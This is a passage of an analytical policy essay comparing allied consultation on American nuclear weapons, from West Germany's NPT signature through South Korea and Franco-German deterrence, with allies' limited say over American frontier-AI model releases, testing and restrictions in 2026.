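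The dispute over the treaty hardened further after Soviet-led forces occupied Czechoslovakia in late August 1968. Kiesinger asked his diplomats what would happen if West Germany never signed. Wilhelm Grewe, still ambassador to NATO, answered that the treaty's failure would be a "benefit" to the alliance, and perhaps even a condition of its future. He conceded that if West Germany's refusal caused the failure, it would severely test the country's relations with its allies, but he thought West Germany could come through. Grewe had drafted Bonn's most detailed list of wishes for nuclear consultation and had watched the planning group from the start. He probably understood the value of consultation as well as almost any West German, but it had not reconciled him to the treaty.

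Schnippenkötter's answer is some evidence against the theory that the United States coerced West Germany into signing. He expected the consequences of refusing to be "objectively low", with "a certain annoyance" among Democrats in the United States. He opposed the treaty, so he had reason to play down the consequences, and other officials in the Foreign Office disagreed with him. Still, he was Bonn's leading specialist on the treaty, and he evidently did not expect the Americans to withdraw their protection over it. West Germany did face milder pressure. According to the Wilson Center, many West Germans thought they had no real choice, because the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and practically all of Europe wanted them to join. But that pressure had been strong since early 1967, and West Germany had still not signed. Nixon, who became president in January 1969, took a gentler approach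 to Bonn than Johnson had, so an increase in American pressure does not explain why West Germany signed that year.

The coalition put off a decision until after the election of 28 September 1969. Brandt then became chancellor in a government of Social Democrats and Liberals, without the Christian Democrats or Strauß. This government signed the treaty on 28 November.

This sequence comes close to a natural experiment. Brandt was foreign minister from December 1966 to October 1969, and West Germany had its permanent seat on the planning group for almost all of that time. He could not get the treaty signed as foreign minister, but he signed it within weeks of becoming chancellor. The seat and the treaty text had stayed the same, while the government in Bonn had changed. Signing was also the first step in *Ostpolitik*, his new policy towards the East, which led to a treaty with Moscow in 1970.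 The Soviets had made West Germany's signature a condition of their own ratification.

A defender of consultation could reply that West Germany's seat in the planning group carried more influence in late 1969 than in early 1967, when the group had hardly begun its work. By late 1969 Bonn had its own consultation arrangements with Washington and had helped to write NATO's guidelines on first use, so perhaps consultation needed time to prove itself. This objection is reasonable, but it would be stronger if the treaty's opponents had changed their minds as their country's influence grew. They mostly kept their opinions, and West Germany signed after voters had changed the government. Grewe was still hoping in September 1968, six months after the consultation arrangements were made, that the treaty would fail, and Strauß was still attacking it in his party's newspaper two weeks before Brandt's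 government signed.

Consultation did matter to the treaty in another way, because even West Germans who were willing to sign would not have wanted to lose their part in NATO's nuclear planning by doing so. When Foster met the West German ambassador in January 1967 to explain the draft, they discussed consultation in the Nuclear Planning Group, among other subjects, according to the archive's summary of *Draft Articles of Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1967). The Germans asked the Americans twelve detailed questions and said they were satisfied with the answers. Rusk worried that if Moscow publicly contradicted those answers, it would help "all those in Germany and Italy who might be looking for a pretext" to oppose the treaty.

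Some opponents did use the issue. In July 1968 Strauß sent Brandt a note, supposedly from French friends, warning that the Soviets might one day claim that West Germany's part in "nuclear NATO" broke the treaty. So the freedom to consult was probably a condition of West Germany's signature, though it was not the reason for it. A treaty with the Soviet wording of 1965 would have required Bonn to give up consultation as well as its hope of a share in nuclear weapons, and even Brandt might have found that unacceptable.

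When Brandt's government signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it attached a note and a declaration setting out its conditions. West Germany then took more than five years to ratify the treaty, while Euratom and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked out how to share the inspections. When parliament voted in February 1974, opponents were still objecting that the meaning of the treaty's first two articles was unclear. West Germany completed ratification on 2 May 1975 with another declaration, reprinted in *Bonn und die Bombe* (Kuentzel, 2014). By then it had sat on the Nuclear Planning Group for more than eight years.

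## 1977–2026: later tests of consultation in place of weapons

### The neutron weapon

Two years after ratifying the Non-Proliferation Treaty, West Germany began a dispute with Washington that tested how much influence consultation gave it. On 6 June 1977 the Washington Post reported that an obscure line in the American budget would fund a "neutron killer warhead". The small thermonuclear warhead gave off more radiation and less blast than an ordinary one. Its designers meant it to kill Soviet tank crews without flattening the towns around them. Many of those towns were in West Germany, where less blast was welcome, but NATO might also be readier to use a less destructive weapon.

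Jimmy Carter, then in his fifth month as president, had not known about the warhead (Viola, 2015). The previous administration had told NATO about it in 1976, as part of a plan to modernise Lance, a short-range missile.

The Americans did not want to build the neutron weapon unless a European ally would take it, and no ally was keen to volunteer to take a weapon that the President might not build. Susan Klingaman, an American diplomat, called this "kind of a circular thing" in an interview published by ADST, an American oral history archive. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt told the West German parliament that his government had told Washington as early as the autumn of 1977 that it would accept neutron weapons on its territory, according to The Press' *Support for Carter* (1978).

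Schmidt had two main conditions. West Germany must not be the only country to take the weapons, and NATO must first offer to give them up in exchange for a Soviet concession, perhaps fewer tanks or fewer of the new SS-20 missiles. Officials worked out a three-step plan. The United States would decide to produce the weapon, NATO would make its offer to Moscow, and if the offer failed, the weapons would go to Europe. Governments that disliked the idea, such as the Dutch, could stay silent while NATO's secretary general announced that the allies agreed.

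The North Atlantic Council was to meet on Monday 20 March 1978 to begin approving the plan. James Goodby, a State Department official who had helped draft it, found a note at his office that morning saying Carter had cancelled the meeting.

Carter sent Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, to explain. Christopher met Schmidt in Hamburg on 31 March. According to his report, in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram from the Embassy in the United Kingdom*, Schmidt wanted Carter to understand that Bonn had "totally agreed" with the Americans on substance and procedure, including deployment in West Germany, and had worked hard to persuade others. Years later George Vest, who went with Christopher, recalled Schmidt adding that he had needed to threaten to resign to get the plan accepted in Bonn. The remark is not in the telegram.

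Even so, Schmidt told Christopher that he would not question the President's judgement, because the decision was Carter's alone. He asked only that Carter delay the announcement until the West German foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, could visit Washington and comment on the text. Genscher came on 4 April. Three days later Carter announced that he would "defer" production, and that his final decision would depend partly on Soviet restraint. Christopher had told Genscher that Carter was leaning strongly against production, so the announcement was milder than the Germans had expected. Genscher's visit may have helped, though Vest thought Genscher was relieved to be rid of the weapon.

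Historians still dispute why Carter changed course. American diplomats told a story that he had prayed one night and decided the weapon was immoral. Viola, who used documents declassified much later, rejects both this story and the idea that European resistance stopped Carter. In Viola's account, Carter feared that using the weapon would lead to a wider nuclear war and concluded that its political costs outweighed its military value. He also quietly let production of the components go ahead. In March 1980 he told Franz Josef Strauß, by then premier of Bavaria, that the Americans were "still building the neutron bomb". Ronald Reagan approved full production in 1981 but kept the weapons in storage.

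Vest heard another explanation from a White House aide: Carter had supposedly believed that the Germans were about to back out, and wanted to drop the plan before they did. If so, West Germany's answer had not reached Carter, who alone would decide, despite months of consultation. However, the story is third-hand, and Christopher told Schmidt that the Americans did not count West Germany among the doubtful allies.

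The affair showed that West Germany could block American nuclear weapons more easily than it could obtain them. Bonn could have kept neutron weapons out, because the Americans would not station them without an invitation, but it could not make the President build them, even after agreeing to everything he had asked. The rules for releasing nuclear weapons had the same imbalance.

Schmidt defended Carter in public but was much less loyal in private. According to the U.S. State Department record of a telephone call between them, Schmidt told Carter that parliament had endorsed both governments' positions by a majority of fifteen, larger than his usual one. William Woessner, a diplomat who worked on German affairs, said that Schmidt never forgave Carter and that it was "a long time before anybody went out on a domestic limb for us". But Schmidt's government responded by pressing the Americans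 to do more about the SS-20, not by reconsidering its promise to go without nuclear weapons.

### The missiles of 1979

The SS-20 could reach Western Europe but not the United States, and the American-Soviet talks on limiting long-range weapons did not cover it. Schmidt feared that the two superpowers would agree on a balance between themselves and leave the Soviets ahead in Europe. He said so publicly in London in October 1977 and raised the concern again with Christopher in Hamburg.

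NATO's High Level Group, a committee of officials under the Nuclear Planning Group, studied what new missiles the alliance might need. In January 1979 Carter discussed the problem on Guadeloupe with Schmidt and the leaders of Britain and France. West Germany was the only one of the four countries without nuclear weapons, but it now had the rank it had sought in the 1960s.

On 12 December 1979 NATO decided to station 572 American missiles in Europe from 1983, and meanwhile to offer the Soviets talks on limiting such weapons. West Germany would receive all 108 of the faster missiles, the Pershing II. NATO would divide the other 464, which were cruise missiles, among West Germany, Britain, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands.

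More recent work by historians, above all Kristina Spohr Readman, presents Schmidt as driving the process towards Guadeloupe and the December decision. Many historians used to treat the decision as Carter's solution to a transatlantic misunderstanding, as Okamoto (2014) explains in *Britain, European Security and the Cold War, 1976–9*. Okamoto concludes that West German leaders gained standing in the alliance's defence policy, as Britain lost it, because they argued for a response to the changing military balance.

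The contents of the decision support this view. Goodby pointed out that the main parts of the neutron plan returned in the missile talks, including the offer to Moscow and the rule that West Germany must not be the only host. Schmidt had asked for both. The neutron affair probably also made Carter more willing to see the missile decision through, since he could hardly let Schmidt down again.

This was more influence than West Germany had in 1978, but its seat in the planning group was only part of the reason. The High Level Group gave German officials a place to work on the details. The Americans also needed West German territory, and Schmidt had a personal invitation to Guadeloupe. West Germany's influence was limited to planning. American soldiers would operate the new missiles, and West Germany did not get a key to them.

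This success, too, hurt Schmidt politically. The missiles led to huge protests, much of his own party turned against them, and his coalition collapsed in 1982. His successor, Helmut Kohl, accepted the first Pershings the next year.

### South Korea

South Korea is the later case that most closely resembles West Germany. It has a nuclear-armed enemy in the other half of a divided nation, depends on American troops, and could probably build a bomb. It secretly started to build one in the 1970s but gave up under American pressure. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975.

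In January 2023 South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol said that if the North Korean threat grew worse, his country might bring in American tactical nuclear weapons or build its own. On 26 April, he and President Joe Biden issued the Washington Declaration, in which Biden promised to "make every effort to consult" South Korea on any use of nuclear weapons on the Korean Peninsula. The two leaders set up a Nuclear Consultative Group to discuss nuclear planning, and Biden agreed to make visits by American forces more visible, including one by a submarine armed with nuclear missiles.

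In return, Yoon declared full confidence in American protection and reaffirmed South Korea's existing obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its civil nuclear agreement with the United States. He therefore gave up little except the hint he had made in January. West Germany could at least give up a proposal for a jointly owned fleet.

The Nuclear Consultative Group is a more modest body than the Nuclear Planning Group. According to The Korea Herald's *S. Korea, US to hold strategic talks on N.K. nuclear deterrence* (2026), a South Korean deputy minister and an American deputy assistant secretary lead it, rather than defence ministers. Because the group has only two members, South Korea does not have to compete with other allies for attention, but it also has none to support it against the Americans, whereas West Germany often had the British or the Italians on its side.

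A larger difference is that South Korea has no weapons under dual key, because the United States removed its last nuclear weapons from the country in 1991. The group works instead on how South Korea's conventional forces would support an American nuclear operation. In July 2024 the two governments approved joint guidelines on nuclear deterrence and operations. They roughly correspond to the guidelines that West Germany helped to write in 1969, but the 2024 text is secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much South Korea contributed. The promise to make "every effort" to consult is about as firm as the one NATO's members received at Athens in 1962.

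The declaration had little visible effect on public opinion. Gallup Korea polls for the Chey Institute, a Seoul foundation, found that about 77% of South Koreans favoured their country having its own nuclear weapons in late 2022, and about 73% a year later. The Asan Institute, a research body in Seoul, found about 76% in favour in 2025. These figures probably overstate demand, because support usually falls when pollsters mention sanctions or the loss of American troops. Still, support should have fallen further if consultation had reassured the public.

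The government's position did change. Yoon stopped talking about a South Korean bomb as an option, and Lee Jae-myung, who became president in June 2025, has also ruled one out. The declaration may have helped, since it would have been awkward for Yoon to profess full confidence in the Americans while still hinting at a bomb. But South Korean leaders also had reason to fear sanctions, because the country depends on trade and imports uranium for its power stations.

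The group has continued without its two founders. Biden left office in January 2025, and South Korea's constitutional court removed Yoon that April over his attempt to impose martial law. The group did not meet again until December, when its statement omitted North Korea and its disarmament for the first time. The two governments restored denuclearisation when they met in Seoul in June 2026, as ABC Color reported in *Seúl y Washington reincorporan la desnuclearización norcoreana a un informe nuclear clave* (2026). On 4 December 2026 South Korea's defence ministry announced that the seventh meeting would take place in Washington on 7 and 8 December. The North Korean leader, Kim Jong-un, was in Beijing that week, and neither he nor his hosts mentioned denuclearisation in their account of the summit.

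Meanwhile South Korea has been asking for more than consultation. In November 2025 the Americans agreed to support its plan for nuclear-powered submarines and to work towards letting it enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel for peaceful purposes. According to The Korea Times' *Vice FM meets US Stimson Center delegation to discuss alliance* (2026), a South Korean vice foreign minister was still discussing the submarines with visiting American experts in September 2026, along with changes to the civil nuclear agreement that Yoon reaffirmed in 2023. South Korea is seeking the changes openly and with American consent, and enriched uranium has an ordinary use as fuel for power stations. But an enrichment plant would also let South Korea make a bomb sooner if it decided to.

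### France, Britain and Germany since 2025

Doubts about American protection have become official in Europe. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, told the Munich Security Conference in February 2026 that "a chasm, a deep rift, has opened between Europe and the United States" (*Speech by the Federal Chancellor at the Munich Security Conference*). He called Germany's dependence on the Americans disproportionate and self-inflicted, and said Germany was leaving it behind. He also rejected calls to write off the United States, and announced that he had begun confidential talks with President Emmanuel Macron about European nuclear deterrence.

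Macron had offered such talks in 2020, during Donald Trump's first term, but Merz's two predecessors, Angela Merkel and Olaf Scholz, showed little interest (MIA, *Merz rules out German nuclear armament*, 2026). Scholz governed for about three years after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 without accepting the offer, so fear of Russia alone does not explain why Germany accepted it later. Trump's return to office is the likelier reason, although Merz's own views must have mattered too.

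On 2 March 2026 Merz and Macron announced a Franco-German "nuclear steering group". According to the German Federal Government's *Joint declaration of President Macron and Chancellor Merz* (2026), it is a forum for discussing doctrine and consulting on the right mix of conventional forces, missile defence and French nuclear weapons. German officials would visit French strategic sites, and German conventional forces would take part in French nuclear exercises.

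The first practical steps came in July, when nuclear-capable French Rafale jets visited the German air base at Nörvenich. Merz announced that German forces would join a French nuclear exercise before the end of the year. By then, nine countries, from Norway to Greece, had joined the wider French scheme, as Höller (2026) reported in *Backed by France, Macron sees Germany as nuclear-deterrence 'vanguard' in Europe*.

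This offer is better in rank than the Nuclear Planning Group, because the President and the Chancellor chair the steering group themselves. It is also more than France would offer Bonn in the 1970s. But France alone decides whether to use its weapons, and it did not promise in either the March or the July declaration to consult the Chancellor first. Bonn worried most about such consultation in 1967, and Germany has less from France on it than it got from President Johnson in 1968. The German Federal Government's *Conclusion of the Franco-German Defence and Security Council* (2026) describes consultations mainly about conventional missiles, missile defence and how to manage a crisis before it becomes nuclear.

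Britain has offered Germany less that is new than France has. In a treaty signed in London in July 2025, the British and German governments agreed to keep up a close dialogue on defence, including nuclear issues. Germany already hears about British nuclear policy in the Nuclear Planning Group, which France has never joined. Britain has gone further with France. In October 2026, British Typhoon fighters escorted French Rafales on a simulated nuclear strike, the first joint airborne exercise of its kind (Ruitenberg 2026, *France, UK carry out joint airborne nuclear-strike exercise for first time*).

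Merz has ruled out German nuclear weapons. "I do not want Germany to think about having its own independent nuclear armament," he said in a podcast in February 2026. He cited the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the 1990 treaty on German reunification. In the 1990 treaty, Germany gave up making, possessing or controlling nuclear weapons, a much broader promise than Adenauer made in 1954.

He did say that German aircraft could in theory carry French or British weapons. But Britain's warheads are currently all for submarine missiles, and France has not offered to share its own.

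German parties and most of the public also reject a national bomb, according to OSW, a research centre in Warsaw. But OSW thinks this could change if relations with the United States collapsed, the Americans withdrew their nuclear protection and Europe had no workable alternative. It cites a poll in which 64% of Germans wanted Europe to develop its own nuclear deterrent. Many Germans, then, would accept a European force, but not a German one, as an answer to American unreliability.

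Germany's seat in the Nuclear Planning Group has lost value, partly because in 1979 NATO ended the system of permanent and rotating members and opened the group to every ally willing to take part. Since then the seat has not set Germany apart from Belgium or Denmark. It still gives Germany a voice in planning for American weapons, but that voice is valuable only if the Americans might use those weapons to defend Germany.

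Merz's government still seems to think they might. Both declarations with France state that their new cooperation will "add to, not substitute for" NATO's arrangements. Germany continues to host American bombs and has ordered American F-35s to carry them. The Americans do not appear to mind the French talks. Höller (2026), in *France, Germany create panel to advance shared nuclear deterrence plans*, took comments by a senior Pentagon official as tacit backing. Germany is keeping its seat at NATO while seeking French protection in case American protection fails.

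### What happened when trust fell

In this table, restraint means that the ally did not start building nuclear weapons of its own.

| Case | What the ally was offered | What the ally promised | Trust in the guarantor | Did restraint last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany, 1977–78 | A part in planning for neutron weapons | To take them on its soil, if others did too | Fell sharply after Carter's reversal | Yes |
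| West Germany, 1979 | A large part in planning new missiles | To host many of them | Uncertain, and probably better after the decision | Yes |
| South Korea, since 2023 | A planning group and "every effort" to consult | To keep to existing nuclear agreements | Full in official statements, weaker in public opinion | So far, though most of the public favours a bomb |
| Germany, 2025–26 | Talks and exercises with France, dialogue with Britain | Conventional support, and to keep to existing treaties | Falling in Washington's case, untested in France's | So far |

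Countries showed restraint in all of these cases even though trust varied a good deal, so it is hard to credit consultation with the result. West Germany held back in 1978 just after consultation had failed it badly. South Korea has held back even though most of its people say they want a bomb. Treaties, the cost of sanctions and dependence on American forces were present in every case and could explain the outcome even without a consultative committee.

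Consultation may have affected how the allies acted on their doubts. Schmidt raised his at the Guadeloupe summit, South Korea asked for submarines and a new nuclear agreement, and Merz went to Paris. Each wanted something from a friendly nuclear power and already had a regular way to ask for it. But some of those requests were for hardware, so consultation did not end the allies' interest in having more than consultation.

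All these arrangements also depend heavily on individual leaders. Carter undid months of allied planning over a weekend, and nothing in the Washington Declaration would stop an American president from ignoring the Nuclear Consultative Group. The same problem will soon affect the French offer, because Macron has to leave office in May 2027 and his successor will decide whether the steering group continues.

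## 2023–2026: what say allies have in American frontier-AI decisions

Only the President could release an American warhead, so West Germany knew whom to ask when it wanted a say. American decisions about frontier AI also depend on a few individuals, but most of them run companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the developers with a clear lead, own their models and decide what to train. An ally that wants to influence those decisions may have to persuade a company, the White House or both.

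### Who decides

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI put few obligations on frontier AI companies, and Donald Trump revoked it. His administration became much more involved in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. On 2 June, Trump signed an order that asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, as Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*.

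Under this order, the US government sees a model before the "trusted partners", the outside organisations that get early access, and helps choose those partners. The government keeps the capability threshold for review secret, so a company has to talk to officials to find out whether its model is covered, as the newsletter *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* points out. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, and *License to model* (2026), a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer, notes that the administration has stressed that the review is voluntary.

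Ten days later, on 12 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and its general-use version, Fable 5, for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States". The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence research institute RUSI, officials were worried about a flaw that might let adversaries get round the model's safeguards. Anthropic cut off all its customers, including Americans, because it would have been difficult to cut off only foreign nationals.

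OpenAI was more careful with its next model, GPT-5.6. On 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and gave the government their names. Officials cleared a general release about twelve days later. In early August the administration reportedly finished a detailed framework for such reviews but did not publish it.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank critical of Trump, argues that these steps amount to a licence that is voluntary "in name only". This seems right about the release of the most capable models, since a company that has watched Anthropic lose its customers overnight will find it hard to refuse a government request. But saying that the government now runs frontier AI would be an exaggeration, because in both cases the companies had already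 trained their models and the dispute was over who could use them.

On 29 September six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary. The companies promised internal controls and independent audits. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) concludes that the United States is sticking to self-regulation. Vice President JD Vance said the same day that the administration would rather work with the companies than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

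Trump then created a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as members (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). An ally that wants to be heard in Washington would probably do best to approach these three men first.

### The allies that might catch up

The American allies most likely to attempt frontier AI of their own are Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Canada. By 2025, companies in most of these countries had trained large general-purpose models. These companies included Mistral in France, Aleph Alpha in Germany, Cohere in Canada, Preferred Networks in Japan, and LG and Naver in South Korea, but none had caught up with the American leaders. Britain is unusual because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an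 American company.

All six have skilled researchers, but getting enough computing power is harder. In 2025 the European Commission announced plans for AI "gigafactories", large computing centres for training the most capable models. It has since proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act to expand the infrastructure behind frontier AI.

In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced around June 2026 that they would design the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". These are mostly defence contractors, and much work remains before they have a trained model. RUSI doubts that such plans will bring real independence, but expects American restrictions to encourage them.

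In 1966, West Germany was perhaps two years from having the material for a bomb. These allies are not that close to matching the leading American AI developers. Some already build capable models and the others could, but catching up would probably take far more money and computing power than they have now.

### Four kinds of access

What allies get from the Americans at present falls into four levels, which have rough counterparts in NATO's nuclear arrangements.

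| Level | What the ally gets | Rough counterpart in NATO |
|---|---|---|
| Information after a decision | News of something the Americans have already settled | The promise of 1967 to keep allies "fully advised" of arms talks with Moscow |
| Testing access | A chance to examine a model for dangers, preferably before its release | American briefings on strategic weapons for the planning group in 1966 |
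| Use of restricted models | Permission to use a model that most customers cannot | Dual key |
| A hearing before a decision | A chance to give its views while the Americans can still change their minds | Consultation on selective release |

An ally can have one of these without the others. For example, a government might test a model thoroughly but get no advance notice of its release.

### What Britain learned about the cryptographic weaknesses

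The best-documented recent case of shared information concerns the cryptography that protects the internet. In the months before December 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI who were testing unreleased models separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of it. The companies said in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic 2026) that they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when".

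The public first heard of the discoveries on Wednesday 2 December, when three American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed them. The agencies said the discoveries affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use" but posed no immediate and widespread threat. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that one of the three, the National Security Agency (NSA), separately urged those running the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to newer encryption. The two messages were hard to reconcile, and Anthropic had added to the confusion that Monday by publishing a different, theoretical attack on the newer encryption. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe the week as chaotic and write that even security experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was.

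On the Thursday, Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms now in use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that his agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms. Asked who had made the discovery and why the details were secret, he said those were questions "for NSA".

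Britain knew more than the public did. It may have known before Wednesday, although Whitehouse did not give a date. He knew enough to say that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the weakness. The prime minister's office also said that Britain agreed with the NSA's assessment, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026).

It is less clear whether Britain had any influence on the announcement. Whitehouse's reply suggests that the Americans controlled what became public, but he would probably have said the same if London had helped to plan it, since intelligence agencies customarily leave public discussion of a secret to the country that supplied it. The companies say openly that they were consulting the American government about disclosure. On the public evidence, the American government gave two private companies the kind of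 hearing that West Germany had once wanted, but only briefed Britain, a close ally.

The briefing was still useful because Britain could make its own decisions about its networks. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their switch to the newer encryption to the first half of 2027. The British agency kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems, but Whitehouse warned organisations not to treat it as optional.

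Britain received the information through the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership much older than frontier AI. Of the other five capable allies, only Canada is a member. On 3 December, Germany's cyber security agency also recommended a quick switch to quantum-safe cryptography, according to *BSI empfiehlt zügigen Umstieg auf quantensichere Kryptografie* (2026). The agency could have based its advice on the American announcement of the day before, so the advice does not show whether Berlin received a briefing.

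### Testing models

Britain has gone further than other allies in testing American models. In 2023 it set up a government institute to do this, now called the AI Security Institute, and in April 2024 it agreed with the United States to test models jointly. Later that year the British and American institutes tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. In November 2024 an international network of such institutes met for the first time, in San Francisco. France, Japan, South Korea and Canada were members in their own right, but Germany took part only through the EU.

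Testing lets a government judge the technology for itself. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, had the institute publish a letter briefing him on the growing risks. He warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, and said this was based partly on what he had heard from the institute and partly on what the heads of AI companies had told him. The latest British budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defence and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has a budget of $15 million. The think tank Third Way considers this far too small in *Check before launch*, its case for compulsory testing. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the British one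 covers much more than testing. But Britain may well have expertise that the Americans would miss, which gives it something to offer in return for access.

This arrangement is weak because it depends on companies' consent. Burnham could only ask companies to be transparent and offer them the institute's help. In the United States, companies also submit models for testing voluntarily. A tester who finds something dangerous can warn the company, but the company decides whether to release the model, perhaps after hearing from Washington.

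Trump's order of June 2026 may also have given allied testers lower priority for access to new models. RUSI reads it as letting the American government see them before any other organisation or country. The framework that followed could be even more restrictive. As of October, outsiders did not know whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026). If it does, Britain could lose its early access under a rule it has never seen.

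Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them and bring in independent experts. France and Germany therefore have a legal claim through the EU that Britain lacks. RUSI prefers this approach to the American one because the EU has published the legal basis for it. But AI companies are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it also regulates them. They may find the British institute easier to trust because it has no such power over them.

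### Using restricted models

Anthropic first gave Mythos to a limited group of organisations so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers found them. On 2 June 2026 it announced that it was widening this group, which RUSI interpreted as partly an attempt to make amends with European organisations that had felt left out. Trump signed his order on early government access the same day. Ten days later, Lutnick's letter cut off all foreigners, including any Europeans who had just gained access.

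The letter made no exception for allies. Its terms applied equally to British and Chinese banks, and to a Canadian engineer in Anthropic's own offices. This was harsher than anything in NATO's nuclear arrangements, which distinguished West Germany from the Soviet Union. But the dual-key system had the same basic weakness, since the Americans could decline to release the warhead. Anthropic's customers never hold the model, which runs on computers the company controls, so Anthropic can withdraw it within hours.

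The suspension was temporary, and it affected American customers as well as allies. By November Anthropic was offering a newer version, Fable 5.2, to the general public, and organisations in cyber security or biomedical research could apply for the matching version of Mythos. But foreign governments had seen that a single letter could interrupt a service their hospitals or banks might one day depend on.

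The delay to GPT-5.6 was milder. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news" and said the company was working to make the model generally available as fast as it could. Foreign users outside the group of trusted partners waited about twelve days, as did most Americans. The wait hardly mattered for ordinary customers, but it could matter more in cyber defence if an organisation with early access can repair its systems while an ally's hospitals wait.

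A company can promise its foreign customers that it will resist such orders. In 2025, Microsoft told Europeans that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its cloud services in Europe. Such a promise is useful, but a lawsuit takes months, and Anthropic had to comply immediately.

War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* warns that each unpredictable pause pushes foreign governments and companies towards Chinese models, which are cheaper and nearly as good. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. West Germany had no comparable alternative source of nuclear protection, except perhaps France.

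### A hearing before the decision

There is no clear public case of an ally giving its views before an American decision on whether to train, release or restrict a frontier model. The order of 12 June is the strongest example of this gap, because it affected every ally and came just before several of their leaders were due to meet Trump.

The leaders of the G7, which includes every capable ally except South Korea, met at Evian in France that month. Trump attended, as did Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. President Macron also met Amodei separately. The suspension was only days old, but according to RUSI, the European leaders and Trump did not discuss the order, and the meeting produced nothing conclusive. Meanwhile, the White House and Anthropic were working together on a way to judge how serious a flaw in a model is. RUSI describes the Europeans as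 trying to join a conversation between the American government and one company.

Burnham came somewhat closer to a hearing on 28 November, when he spoke to Amodei and Hassabis. His office said he would speak to Altman within days. He asked what they were seeing in their research, how worried they were about the pace of progress and what governments should do. The calls gave him direct access to the people who decide what to train, which is more than most heads of government can expect. But the companies had not asked for his opinion on a particular model, and nothing obliges them to speak to him again. Schmidt's invitation to Guadeloupe in 1979 also depended on who he was and what the other leaders needed from him.

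Allies may have had more of a hearing in private. Governments do not usually publish what they say to each other about national security, and the details of West Germany's nuclear consultations took decades to come out. Still, the published rules leave little room for consultation. The order of 2 June allows up to 30 days to review a model, compared with the hours NATO would have had to consult on using nuclear weapons. That would be plenty of time to ask the British, French or Japanese government for an opinion, but RUSI describes the early access as exclusive to the American government.

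### Proposals in Washington

The Center for American Progress describes two bills introduced in Congress by August 2026, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with some of the problems frontier AI raises. It wants Congress to go further and set clear requirements for frontier models. Under its proposal, the President could restrict a model temporarily but would have to disclose the restriction. Companies could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to overrule it.

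Under any of these laws, an ally would have to persuade a single regulator with published rules, whereas it now has to deal with several companies and a secret framework. The Center for American Progress also wants any restriction on a model to be public and open to challenge in court. These changes would help allies anticipate decisions, but the regulator would answer to the President and Congress, and it would be part of the same department that cut off foreign users in June.

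Third Way argues that a model that fails its review should not reach the public at all. If Washington applied this rule to an American model, Germans and Koreans would be protected from it, or deprived of it, along with Americans. Their governments would have the same interest in the result as the American government, but a purely domestic review would give them no formal say.

Some campaigners want other countries to have a larger role. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe the October launch of Team Human, a movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down. Other governments would have to sign such an agreement, so they would have a part in writing the rules. The Trump administration has not adopted the idea. Clayton's statement on the cryptographic weaknesses said the companies must act in the interest of "the American people and the world", but he described cooperation only between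 the companies and the federal government.

### The Manchester Compact

The most developed allied proposal is British. Andy Burnham said in September 2026 that governments, not technology companies, must take the biggest decisions about AI (Koopman 2026, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*). He wants the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will lead in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. According to Stanciuc (2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*), he is offering Britain as an honest broker.

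On 30 November Burnham set out four principles, which his office calls guardrails:

- AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents, so that governments and the public know about them.
- Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public should be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

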